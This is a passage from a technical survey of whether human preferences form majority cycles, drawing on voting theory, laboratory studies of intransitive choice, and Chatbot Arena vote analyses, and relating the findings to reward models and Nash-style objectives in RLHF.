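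That conclusion depends on whose preferences the reward model should capture. In the weighted model, a randomly chosen person prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the weight of response $i$. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with a score of $\log \lambda_i$ for response $i$. Scores therefore represent the preferences of the whole population perfectly, without cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from drawing a small panel of labelers from that population.

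For example, if three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the population prefers the first to the second by 67 to 33 percent, the second to the third by the same margin, and the first to the third by 80 to 20. A panel of three random labelers still produces a majority cycle 2.5 percent of the time. This chance approaches zero as the panel grows.

The theorem's guarantee weakens as the panel grows. If the best response has twice the weight of the worst, the proof gives each triple at least a 1 in 13,824 chance of cycling with three labelers, but only about 1 in 8 million with five. The real chances can be much higher. With enough responses, some will be so evenly matched that even a large panel produces cycles among them, though by slim margins. These cycles are sampling noise if the panel stands in for a larger public, but they would be real if a developer only wanted to satisfy the panel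 itself.

### A cycle or no winner at all

Whether the responses contain a cycle also matters less than whether they have a Condorcet winner, because cycles among the responses that winner beats don't change the Nash policy when there is no penalty. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, having no Condorcet winner implies a cycle, but a cycle can also occur when there is a Condorcet winner.

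In their random models, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists also falls to zero as responses are added, but much more slowly. With $m$ labelers, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil}.$$

With three labelers, the probability of a Condorcet winner scales as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the number of responses $n$, so a hundred times as many responses makes a winner only about ten times less likely. With large panels, the scaling is close to $1/n$. As responses are added, some cycle therefore becomes nearly certain long before a Condorcet winner becomes rare. In the weighted model, this again applies to a panel and not to the population, where the response with the largest weight is always the Condorcet winner.

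### How often real groups produce cycles

Under impartial culture, three options form a cycle 5.6 percent of the time with three voters and 8.8 percent of the time with very many. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) also gives 6.25 percent for large electorates if every way of dividing the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. These probabilities are well below the 25 percent chance of a cycle when separate groups vote at random on each pair, because here the same consistent people vote on all three pairs.

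The 8.8 percent figure depends on the impartial culture assumption, under which every contest is a tie on average, so chance decides the majorities however many people vote. If the population leans even slightly one way on each pair, the majorities become more likely to match those leanings as the electorate grows. The probability of a cycle then approaches zero, or one if the leanings themselves form a cycle.

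Real preferences also have structure that tends to prevent cycles. Suppose annotators care only about length, and each prefers the response closer to their own ideal length. Voting theorists call such preferences single-peaked. The majority then prefers whichever response is closer to the median annotator's ideal, so its preferences rank responses by distance from that ideal and cannot cycle. This guarantee disappears when several qualities matter. Song describes a model with several dimensions in which cycles still vanish in large electorates, but it assumes that voters' ideal points follow a normal distribution.

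Evidence about real groups was scarce for a long time. According to Song, researchers published only 47 empirical studies of the paradox between 1955 and 2010, covering 265 elections. As evidence that cycles occur in real data, Liu and colleagues cite *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001), which found a cycle in a poll about Danish voters' preferred prime minister. But Kurrild-Klitgaard presented the poll as an unusual case, because earlier research had found few real cycles and none in a large electorate.

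Larger counts of these cycles now exist. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses surveys from 59 countries and converts each person's ratings of parties or candidates into a ranking. Song did the same with German surveys from 1977 to 2019 that asked about politicians. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examines ranked ballots from public elections and small online polls. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers rankings of many options by few voters, drawn from sources such as sports results, music charts and comparisons of cities.

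| Source | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barbaro and Kurella | 253 national elections | 5 of 8,099 triples cyclic (0.06%) |
| Song | 1,022 German surveys | 206 of 181,579 triples cyclic (0.11%), including some with ties |
| Todd and Volić | 1,936 elections in the US, Scotland and Australia | 16 without a Condorcet winner (0.8%) |
| Todd and Volić | 22,309 small online polls | 26% without a Condorcet winner |
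| *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* | Rankings from many fields | 14% without a Condorcet winner; 63% for city rankings |

In large electorates, cycles are roughly a hundred times rarer than impartial culture predicts. Barbaro and Kurella found only one election without a Condorcet winner, Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it had one after they weighted the survey to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. They also mention an analysis by Desai and Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections, most of which had no strict Condorcet winner. But every election had at least one party that no rival beat, so this is not evidence of cycles at the top.

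Close contests alone do not produce cycles, as the Dutch election of 2017 illustrates. In a survey of 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the Greens by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle, because D66 also beat the Greens. But only people who rank the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 third fully support both reversals, and just 50 respondents did so. Barbaro and Kurella attribute the general absence of cycles to this sort of structure, in which voters rarely rank the middle party last, even though strictly single-peaked electorates hardly exist. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, only 1.3 percent of the datasets are strictly single-peaked, yet 86 percent have a Condorcet winner.

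Cycles may be rare in politics because a left-right scale organizes so many opinions. They are just as rare for films, which have no such obvious scale. Song cites Mattei's analysis of Netflix ratings, which compared films in groups of three with more than 350 raters each. Between 0.04 and 0.06 percent of the groups formed a cycle.

When cycles do occur in public elections, the margins can be tiny. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council race with roughly 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon head-to-head by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. A model that gives each candidate a single score can't represent this cycle, but the error would matter very little, since a rule that always chose Arab would lose only to Worlobah, and by only 15 votes.

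The small groups look different and resemble annotation data more closely, because a few people judge many options. The online polls that had a winner averaged 33 ballots and 9 options. The 26 percent without a winner overstates the frequency of cycles because it includes ties for first place. A cycle in a small sample may also be weak evidence about the wider population's preferences, so Regenwetter et al. ask whether the majority order in a sample matches the one in the population.

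Liu and colleagues could still be right that some cycle nearly always exists. A hundred responses contain 161,700 triples, and about 183 of them would be cyclic at the rate in Song's surveys. Language-model responses may not cycle at that rate, and votes on chatbots can help show whether they do. Even if they do, the cycles may all be among responses that lose to a Condorcet winner.

The election data also help estimate how often a milder failure occurs, where preferences have no cycle but the fitted scores favor the wrong response. Barbaro and Kurella report that 93.4 percent of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners. If all pairs are compared equally often, reward maximization without a penalty chooses the Borda winner, so it would have missed the majority favorite in about one election in fifteen. Genuine cycles at the top were much rarer. If annotators resemble these voters, a Nash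 objective would more often change the answer by finding a majority favorite that the scores missed than by mixing responses when no favorite exists.

### When reward maximization still finds the majority winner

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), who also proved the theorems about random rankings, defend reward models. They ask why RLHF works well in practice if its scores follow the Borda count and can therefore pass over a Condorcet winner, and answer that developers usually pay for only one judgment per comparison.

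The theorem assumes that exactly one labeler compares each pair of responses. One person may judge every pair, or different people may judge different pairs, and the judgments may contain cycles. Under this assumption, if one response wins all its comparisons, the fitted scores rank it first. If the judgments form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce that ranking.

The reason is that every recorded preference is now either 0 or 1. A response's Borda score then depends only on how many rivals it beat. A Condorcet winner among $n$ responses has $n-1$ wins, and every other response has at most $n-2$. (As before, the best-fitting score of a response that never loses is infinite.)

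The condition is realistic in one respect. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's description of its process, in which a labeler ranked four to nine responses to a prompt and so gave a judgment on every pair. But the "majority" in each comparison is then one person. If the same labeler ranks all the responses, the theorem guarantees only that the scores put that labeler's favorite first.

Using a different labeler for each pair doesn't solve this. Suppose the population prefers one response to each of its rivals by 60 to 40 percent. With independent labelers, that response wins all its comparisons 22 percent of the time against three rivals and less than 2 percent of the time against eight. In Xing's example, one judgment per pair makes A, the population's favorite, the winner in 36 percent of datasets, B in 35 percent and C in 5 percent. The remaining 24 percent contain a cycle, although the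 population's preferences don't. The theorem holds in all of these datasets, yet the scores rank A first only slightly more often than B.

The defense is weakened further because a reward model learns from many prompts at once. If annotators compare similar responses on thousands of similar prompts, their individual judgments average out to roughly the population's preference probabilities. The scores would then follow the Borda count again, even though no pair received more than one label.

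Xiao and colleagues call the favorable result "largely incidental" and propose a more deliberate version. Developers would collect several votes on each pair of responses and fit the scores to the majority verdicts instead of the individual votes. Responses would then rank by the number of rivals they beat, an old voting method called the Copeland rule, so a Condorcet winner would always come first. In Xing's example, A would have two wins, B one and C none.

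This method needs many more votes, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. A developer would need nearly 70 votes on a pair to identify the majority correctly 95 percent of the time when its true share is 59.9 percent. The method also discards the size of each majority. With the three types of annotator at the start of this section, each response would have one win and one loss, so all three responses would receive the same score, whereas the Nash policy uses the margins to favor A.

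## Laboratory experiments on individual people, and how cycles are told apart from noise

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), which advocates of the Nash objective cite as evidence of intransitive preferences, describes experiments designed to produce them. Tversky wanted to know whether an experimenter could reliably produce cycles, and under what conditions. He wrote that he was not asking whether human preferences are transitive in general. Earlier experiments had looked for significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity and found none. Psychologists and economists have argued ever since Tversky's paper about whether his cycles were real, and much of the argument concerns how to tell a cycle from noise.

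### Tversky's gambles

Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a set of five. Each gamble paid a prize with some probability and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. The 25-cent difference in prize between neighboring gambles is easy to see, while the difference in probability is not. Tversky expected some people to ignore the probabilities when comparing neighboring gambles and take the larger prize. He expected the same people to choose e over a, because the difference in probability between those two is too big to ignore. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to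 a.

This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder, and it can be sensible. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two candidates' IQs are within 3 points of each other, she treats them as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one. If the gap is larger, she hires the one with the higher IQ. Three candidates have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and six, four and two years of experience. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but the third to the first because of the 4-point gap in IQ.

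After a preliminary session with eighteen Harvard undergraduates, Tversky invited back the eight who leaned toward the predicted pattern, favoring the larger prize in at least three of the four neighboring pairs and e over a. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose 20 times between the gambles in each pair, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. One student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, yet chose e over a 85 percent of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and the violation was significant for five of them by Tversky's test.

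In an interview afterward, another student described the rule almost exactly. When asked whether the rule might make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Because of the screening, six out of eight doesn't show how common such people are. A separate group of 36 unscreened students is a better guide. They saw the neighboring pairs and the extreme pair three times each, and 13 met the screening standard, compared with about 6 (16 percent) expected if all 36 had flipped coins. When Tversky doubled the differences in probability, only 6 students met it, so the cycles seem to have depended on differences small enough to overlook.

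Tversky found a similar pattern when students chose between hypothetical college applicants. Fifteen of 36 students passed the screening, and he then adjusted the applicants' scores to suit the threshold each student seemed to use. About 31 percent of the triples were cyclic, compared with the 20 percent he would have expected from noisy choices that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity.

### What errors alone produce

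That 20 percent baseline is high because errors alone can easily create cycles. Suppose someone truly ranks A above B above C, and each of the three comparisons independently goes wrong with probability $e$. A cycle appears if only the comparison of A with C goes wrong, or if the other two both go wrong and that one doesn't. The total probability is

$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

| Error rate per comparison | Chance of a cycle | Chance of the same cycle in two separate rounds |
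|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 18.75% | 2.2% |
| 50% (coin flips) | 25% | 3.1% |

A dataset in which 15 percent of triples are cyclic could therefore come from people with consistent rankings who make mistakes about 18 percent of the time. Tversky also noted that, with many options, counting cyclic triples can't distinguish the most circular preferences possible from coin flips, because both make about a quarter of the triples cyclic. He recommended choosing a few comparisons carefully and repeating each many times, instead of repeating many comparisons a few times.

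Repeating each choice removes most of the noise. If someone errs 25 percent of the time, fewer than 1 in 100 sets of 20 repeated choices will have a majority for the wrong option. Repetition helps much less when the person is nearly indifferent, since the majority can then favor either option.

### One person with several rankings

People may also want different things at different times, and repeating the questions doesn't solve that problem. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places at a time. Over many meetings, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. She always picks the nearer place, but she teaches in three different buildings, one each on Mondays, Wednesdays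 and Fridays. Her ranking is consistent on each day, but her choices across the days violate weak stochastic transitivity, which is the Condorcet paradox within one person.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a mixture model, in which a person may switch between rankings but always follows a consistent one. As with groups of consistent voters, the three percentages around a cycle can add up to at most 200. The adviser's percentages add up to exactly 200. The researchers contrast her with a second adviser, who chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent and C over A 30 percent. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but his percentages add up to 210, which no mixture of consistent rankings can produce.

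When they applied this test to Tversky's eight students, six had choices outside the limits, but the departure was clearly significant for only one and borderline for another. Any consistent ranking must disagree with at least one of the five links in the cycle from a to e and back, so under a mixture of such rankings the percentages for the five links can total at most 400. The student described above had a total of 410, an excess that could easily be chance ($p = 0.34$).

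Tversky's original significance test was also flawed, because it relied on a standard chi-square distribution, which is wrong when the hypothesis consists of inequalities. Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. The correction got little attention. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction. They counted 110 studies published after 1985 that still credited him with showing violations of transitivity or of rational choice models. However, a Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson in 2005 favored Tversky's conclusion over the other models it considered, which did not include mixtures of rankings.

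Regenwetter and colleagues also examined data from more than 20 other studies. Of 107 datasets that pooled many people's choices, four significantly violated the mixture model, about as many as would be expected by chance. In the two earlier studies with many repetitions per individual and no screening, none of the five people violated the model, though four of the twelve birds did.

They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students, using his gambles in 2007 dollars and two new sets of gambles. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles within each set. Only one student violated the model significantly, in two of the three sets. Simulations suggest that the test would have caught about 77 percent of violations chosen at random, but would be less likely to catch mild ones.

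The replication also confirms that the number of cycles is a poor guide to whether preferences are intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues split each student's answers into 20 rounds, which gave 200 triples for each set of gambles. The two significant violations had 29 and 46 cyclic triples, but other sets of choices had up to 55 and were still compatible with consistent rankings.

### Repeating questions to measure the error rate

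Passing the mixture test does not prove that anyone is consistent. In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) imagines a group in which a third of people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a third have the opposite cycle, and a third rank X above Y above Z. Two-thirds of the group choose X over Y, two-thirds choose Y over Z, and two-thirds choose X over Z. These proportions pass every test above, even though two-thirds of the people have circular preferences.

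Failing the test doesn't prove a cycle either. The second adviser might have a single ranking of A over B over C and make mistakes on the three pairs 10, 10 and 30 percent of the time.

In experiments using Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, everyone answers the same questions twice. The model assumes that each person has one true pattern of preferences throughout, which may be circular, and that each question has its own error rate. If someone answers a question differently the second time, at least one answer was an error, so researchers can use these disagreements to estimate the error rates and then how many people have each pattern. The evidence for real cycles comes mainly from people who repeat the same cycle, which people whose true preferences aren't circular rarely do by accident.

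The data came from an experiment in which Butler and Pogrebna asked 100 people to choose among the gambles in 11 triples. In one triple, X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5, with each gamble's three outcomes equally likely. X pays more than Y two-thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two-thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five-ninths of the time. Butler and Pogrebna expected people to choose whichever gamble was more likely to pay more, which would produce a cycle.

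Many people did have a cycle, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted, choosing Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Twenty-six people gave those answers in both rounds, and nobody repeated the predicted cycle. Birnbaum estimates that 51 percent of people truly had this reverse pattern, and that 34 and 38 percent had it in two other triples. The average across all 11 triples was 18 percent, which he notes is higher than in earlier studies with similar choices. He points out that the direction fits regret theory, in which people give extra weight to large amounts they might miss out on.

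This triple also shows that individual cycles can produce a strong cycle in a crowd. In the first round, 59 of the 100 people gave the reverse pattern. Pooling everyone's answers from Birnbaum's table gives 77 percent choosing Y over X, 75 percent choosing Z over Y, and 85 percent choosing X over Z. These percentages add up to 237, far above 200, the highest total possible if everyone had a consistent ranking and made no errors.

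But the cycle weakened quickly. Between the rounds, Butler and Pogrebna asked everyone to rank the three gambles, which forces a consistent order. In the second round, only 39 people gave the reverse pattern, and the group split exactly in half between Y and Z. The change also makes the 51 percent estimate less secure, because the model assumes that true preferences stay the same. The model fitted this triple poorly, but it fitted the triples with the 34 and 38 percent estimates acceptably.

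### Using response times

Economists also use response times to identify errors. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, and they make more mistakes when two options seem almost equally good, so slow choices are more likely to be mistakes. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) base a test on this pattern in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, a working paper first circulated in 2022. They conclude that a person really prefers $x$ to $y$ if the person chose $x$ at least as often as $y$ within every possible time limit, and more often within at least one. If this holds for every link in a cycle, they count the cycle as genuine. The method assumes that errors average out to zero, but almost nothing else about their distribution.

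They applied the test to two existing experiments with lotteries. In one, 60 people chose between each pair of lotteries 12 times under each of four conditions. In the other, 30 people chose between each pair 20 times while in a brain scanner. The table gives averages across people. A loop here is any sequence of lotteries that returns to its starting point.

| | 60-person experiment | 30-person experiment |
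|---|---|---|
| Loops that look cyclic from choices alone | 21% | 15% |
| Of these, cycles confirmed by response times | 19% | 40% |
| Loops where the test could determine every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Of these, genuine cycles | 19% | 14% |

Most apparent cycles remain unconfirmed, so they could be real or noise. The percentages are not comparable with the rates for triples above, because the loops include longer sequences and one odd preference can make many loops cyclic.

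One person in the smaller experiment chose a 41 percent chance of $400 over a 38 percent chance of $425 in 65 percent of trials, and chose the $425 lottery over a 35 percent chance of $450 in 90 percent. But the same person chose the $450 lottery over the $400 one in 60 percent of trials. Response times confirmed all three preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that the most frequent cycles were of this kind, in which people accept several small trade-offs but reject their combined effect. Tversky's mechanism has the same structure.

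This evidence, which they call conclusive, depends on speed measuring the strength of a preference in the same way for every pair. Suppose the adviser with three classrooms took equally long over every decision. Within any time limit, she would choose each option over the next one in the cycle two-thirds of the time, and the test would classify her preferences as circular even though she always picked the nearest place. The method excludes her case by assuming that someone with a consistent ranking decides faster between the best and worst options than between neighboring ones.

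Earlier analyses of the smaller experiment had reached different conclusions. Kalenscher and colleagues, who ran it, used an index that classified 18 of the 30 people as intransitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, compared statistical models of the same choices. A transitive model best fitted the choices of 14 people, and a model that allows cycles best fitted those of 7. They could not classify the other 9.

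### Moral judgments

Choices between gambles may be unusually prone to cycles because they force people to trade one number against another. Moral judgments are closer to some of the comparisons that annotators make. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tested 28 people for transitive moral preferences. Everyone's choices were compatible both with a single ranking plus errors and with a mixture of consistent rankings. The single-ranking model performed poorly when it allowed only rare errors, so people's choices were not very predictable, although they were transitive as far as the tests could tell.

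In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) describe the design. People read pairs of short scenarios that violate different moral principles, such as loyalty or physical care, and choose the worse violation. A possible weakness, they note, is that studies like this combine a person's answers across different scenarios. In their tests of language models, similar averaging created consistent rankings that did not exist in the separate sets of scenarios.

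*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022) asked people how many civilians should be sacrificed in 21 versions of a wartime dilemma. It too found that judgments respected the axioms of rational choice, which include transitivity.

### From gambles to annotated text

Tversky's experiments support the claim that people can be intransitive, but not the stronger claim by Tiapkin and colleagues that real human judgments "often violate" transitivity. Even the studies with the strongest evidence for cycles mostly used options chosen to produce them, and none estimated how often people have circular preferences among ordinary pieces of text.

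Some objections to these studies, however, matter less for fine-tuning than for psychology. Regenwetter and colleagues want to know whether people are rational, so they treat a cycle caused by switching between rankings as a false alarm. A developer has to predict the choices people make, and a cycle in the choice probabilities is the same problem for a score whether it comes from one person switching, several people disagreeing or someone with truly circular preferences. For this purpose, weak stochastic transitivity is the right condition to test. The most relevant reanalysis of Tversky is therefore Iverson and Falmagne's, which left one significant violation among eight screened students.

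Tversky's theory gives some reason to expect fewer cycles with text than with gambles. He distinguished between judging each option as a whole, which always gives a consistent ranking, and comparing options one attribute at a time. With three or more attributes, the second method guarantees transitivity only if each difference counts in proportion to its size. He thought people were more likely to judge options as a whole when they saw them one after another, and more likely to compare attributes when the display presented one attribute at a time. Reading two long answers in turn is closer to the first situation, while following a checklist of accuracy, tone and length is closer to the second. If an annotator using the checklist ignored small differences in accuracy and chose the shorter answer instead, three answers could form a cycle, as the job candidates did.

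Annotators usually judge a given pair only once, so ordinary annotation data can't be used to estimate an individual's error rate or to tell a stable cycle from a slip. When labelers rank several responses at once, the data reveal even less about individual cycles, because a ranking cannot contain one.

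## Cycles in human votes on model outputs

People's votes on language models' answers are the most direct evidence of whether preferences cycle in the data developers use. Millions of such votes exist, but few datasets have enough votes on three answers to the same prompt to show a cycle.

The usual way of collecting preferences cannot reveal a majority cycle, which requires at least three responses to the same prompt. In the dataset that *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes, several people compare only two responses to each prompt. The dataset also excludes samples on which annotators disagreed strongly, although disagreement among people whose individual preferences are consistent is the most likely source of such a cycle.

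Some datasets have many responses per prompt but derive the preferences from a number attached to each response. SHP-2, for example, uses comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and treats one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026, *LFQA-HP-1M*). These preferences can't form a cycle, because the scores rank the comments. *LFQA-HP-1M* combines SHP-2 with two much smaller sources to produce 1.3 million human preferences, nearly all of which have this limitation.

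Two other popular datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, also contain several responses to each prompt, but AI models supplied the judgments. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls them "synthetic approximations of human preferences". A cycle in these datasets would be evidence about AI judges.

Chatbot Arena, the website that Chiang and colleagues built, collects human votes. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Each prompt provides only one pair of answers, but the same two models are compared on many prompts, so researchers can check whether model A usually beats model B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Most of the available evidence is about such cycles between models.

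### Testing a network of comparisons

The Arena leaderboard can't show a cycle, even if the votes contain one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Arena ranks models that have never been compared directly by assuming transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, the leaderboard places A above C. To test that assumption, researchers need the votes themselves.

For three responses, we checked additivity by adding up the log-odds around the loop. Xing shows that the same test works for any network of comparisons, where Bradley-Terry scores fit the probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of compared pairs.

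If each pair's log-odds is the difference between the two models' scores, the log-odds around any loop sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can set one model's score to zero and calculate every other model's score by adding log-odds along a path of comparisons. All paths to a model give the same score, so the scores reproduce every pair's log-odds.

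The winning probabilities in the first section's example of a cycle were 70, 60 and 60 percent, which correspond to log-odds of 0.847, 0.405 and 0.405. These add up to 1.66 rather than zero, so no set of scores fits them.

Totals from real votes are never exactly zero, so researchers also need to measure how far the votes are from fitting. With three options, we divided the total evenly among the pairs. In a network with many overlapping loops, the equivalent is to find the scores $r$ that minimize

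$$\sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\big(\ell_{ij} - (r_i - r_j)\big)^2,$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the log-odds that model $i$ beats model $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is that pair's share of the votes. The differences $r_i - r_j$ are the part of the log-odds that scores can express, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. The cyclic share is, as before, the cyclic part's portion of the total squared log-odds, now weighted by votes.

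In *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) use the same kind of split to study dominance among animals. They prefer it to counting cyclic triples because the count doesn't always rise as preferences get further from transitive. But even a large cyclic share doesn't prove that a cycle exists, as the table in the first section showed.

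### The cyclic share of Arena votes

Xing applied the method to 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Xing excluded ties, which made up 31 percent of the votes, then pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then models outside the largest connected group. This left 32 models, 74 of the 496 possible pairs and 15,001 votes, or about 200 per pair. It takes 31 pairs to connect 32 models without a loop. Each of the other 43 pairs closes a loop, so the data contain 43 independent loops on which scores could fail to fit the votes.

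The cyclic share was 4.2 percent. Some of that is noise, since even votes that followed the Bradley-Terry model would not produce loops that sum to exactly zero. To estimate how much, Xing fitted Bradley-Terry scores and used them to simulate 2,000 datasets with the same number of votes on each pair. The average cyclic share in these simulations was 2.5 percent, and only 5 percent of the simulations had a share above 3.5 percent. Under the fitted model, the probability of a share of at least 4.2 percent was 0.008.

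The votes probably don't fit any set of scores exactly, but the misfit is very small. Xing measures it in bits of information lost per vote, where a fair coin flip carries one bit. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits compared with using each pair's observed win rate. After subtracting the loss that noise alone would cause, about 0.0013 bits remain.

Xing also shows that when contests are fairly even, the information lost, in nats, is about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part (a bit is about 0.69 nats). A loss of 0.0013 bits therefore corresponds to a typical cyclic part of about 0.085 in log-odds. This means the true win rates typically differ from the best scores' predictions by about 2 percentage points, for example 52 percent instead of 50.

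Such a small misfit can be statistically clear because there are so many votes. A likelihood-ratio test on the same data gave 70.6, while votes that fitted the scores would give about 43 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. The excess of 27.6 grows in proportion to the number of votes. If the win rates were still off by about 2 points, a tenth of the votes would give an excess of only about 3, which is too small to detect, while ten times the votes would give 276 and a tiny p-value.

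A 2-point departure from the vote split that the scores predict can reverse a majority only if the predicted split is closer than 52 to 48. Some pairs must depart by more than this typical amount, but majority cycles caused by departures of about this size would mostly involve models of nearly equal strength. Xing's result is evidence that scores don't predict the votes exactly, but it doesn't establish that any three models form a majority cycle.

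The result remained significant when Xing required 50 votes per pair ($p = 0.046$) or 200 ($p = 0.008$), but it also depends somewhat on how ties are handled. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, the p-value rose to 0.06, and including pairs with fewer votes weakened the result further. Xing suggests that the many ties dilute a real effect.

Xing expected limited attention to cause more of these departures when answers are hard to evaluate, and the results by topic weakly support this. The cyclic share was 8.1 percent for coding prompts, compared with 4.5 percent expected from noise, and 4.1 percent for creative prompts, compared with 2.9 percent. Mathematics prompts showed no excess. But each topic had few votes, and even the coding result could be due to chance ($p = 0.088$).

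### Misfit without cycles

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a much larger set of Arena votes, 1.8 million on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. It found a regular pattern that violates the Bradley-Terry model without creating cycles. When two closely related models were compared, the better one won more often than their scores predicted. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied only 60.3 percent.

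Bakshi and colleagues describe this with a multiplier on the difference between two scores:

$$\log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = k_{ij}(s_i - s_j).$$

For unrelated models, $k$ is 1. The researchers estimated $k$ for three kinds of related models, leaving out ties, and repeated the analysis on a smaller set of newer votes.

| Relationship | 2023–24 votes | 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model, such as GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 1.37 | 1.23 |
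| Sizes of one model, such as Llama 3 8B and 70B | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| Different generations from one company | 1.12 | 1.16 |

The 2025 estimates are uncertain, and each is compatible or nearly compatible with no effect. Together, they point in the same direction as the earlier estimates.

As with the consistency values that Bertrand and colleagues fitted to chess players, a positive $k$ rules out cycles, but the log-odds around a loop still do not sum to zero. Suppose a new version of a model has a score of 1, the old version 0.5 and an unrelated rival 0. The new version beats the old with log-odds of 1.37 × 0.5, or 0.685, and the old version beats the rival with log-odds of 0.5. These sum to 1.185, but the new version beats the rival with log-odds of only 1. A test like Xing's would classify the difference of 0.185 as cyclic.

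Voters declared more ties between versions of one model than between unrelated models (44 percent compared with 35 percent), but when they did choose a winner, their votes were less evenly split. An old idea in the theory of choice probably explains this. Two near-copies share most of their qualities, so people compare them on the few details that differ, and the better one wins clearly. A choice between two very different answers is more a matter of taste. The result conflicts with Xing's account, which predicts that votes should be closer to even when two answers are hard to tell apart.

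Bakshi and colleagues also tested whether a model that can represent cycles predicts new Arena votes better than plain scores, as it should if the votes contain strong, stable cycles. Their model, which has four extra numbers for each chatbot, reduced the prediction error by at most 0.0002 nats per vote, out of a total of about 1.05. It did worse than plain scores on pairs of chatbots that were not in the data used to fit it. A correction for related chatbots, which adds only six numbers in all, reduced the error by about 0.001 nats, mostly by predicting ties better. This correction changed chatbots' ratings by only 2.2 Elo points on average, which shifts the win probability in a close contest by about 0.3 percentage points.

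Xing's p-value is also in doubt because Xing's simulations assume that votes are independent. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes in the 2023–24 data varied 1.71 times as much as independent votes would. Xing's likelihood-ratio test shows a similar excess, 70.6 against 43, or 1.64 times. Some of this excess could come from users who vote repeatedly, or from changes in the voters and their prompts over time, neither of which requires preferences that scores can't express.

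### A majority cycle among weaker models

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, looked directly for majority cycles in 33,000 Arena conversations involving 20 models. Their method treats the vote margins as payoffs in a game and finds the equilibrium mixture of models. It then removes the models in that mixture and repeats this with the rest. If one model beats all the others, the first round removes only that model, but if there is a cycle at the top, it removes the models in the cycle together.

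GPT-4 beat all 19 other models, and the next four models also came out alone. The method found a single three-way cycle, among the models ranked 12th to 14th:

| Winner | Loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4-Raven-14B | ChatGLM-6B | 20 votes |
| ChatGLM-6B | GPT4All-13B-Snoozy | 2 votes |
| GPT4All-13B-Snoozy | RWKV-4-Raven-14B | 2 votes |

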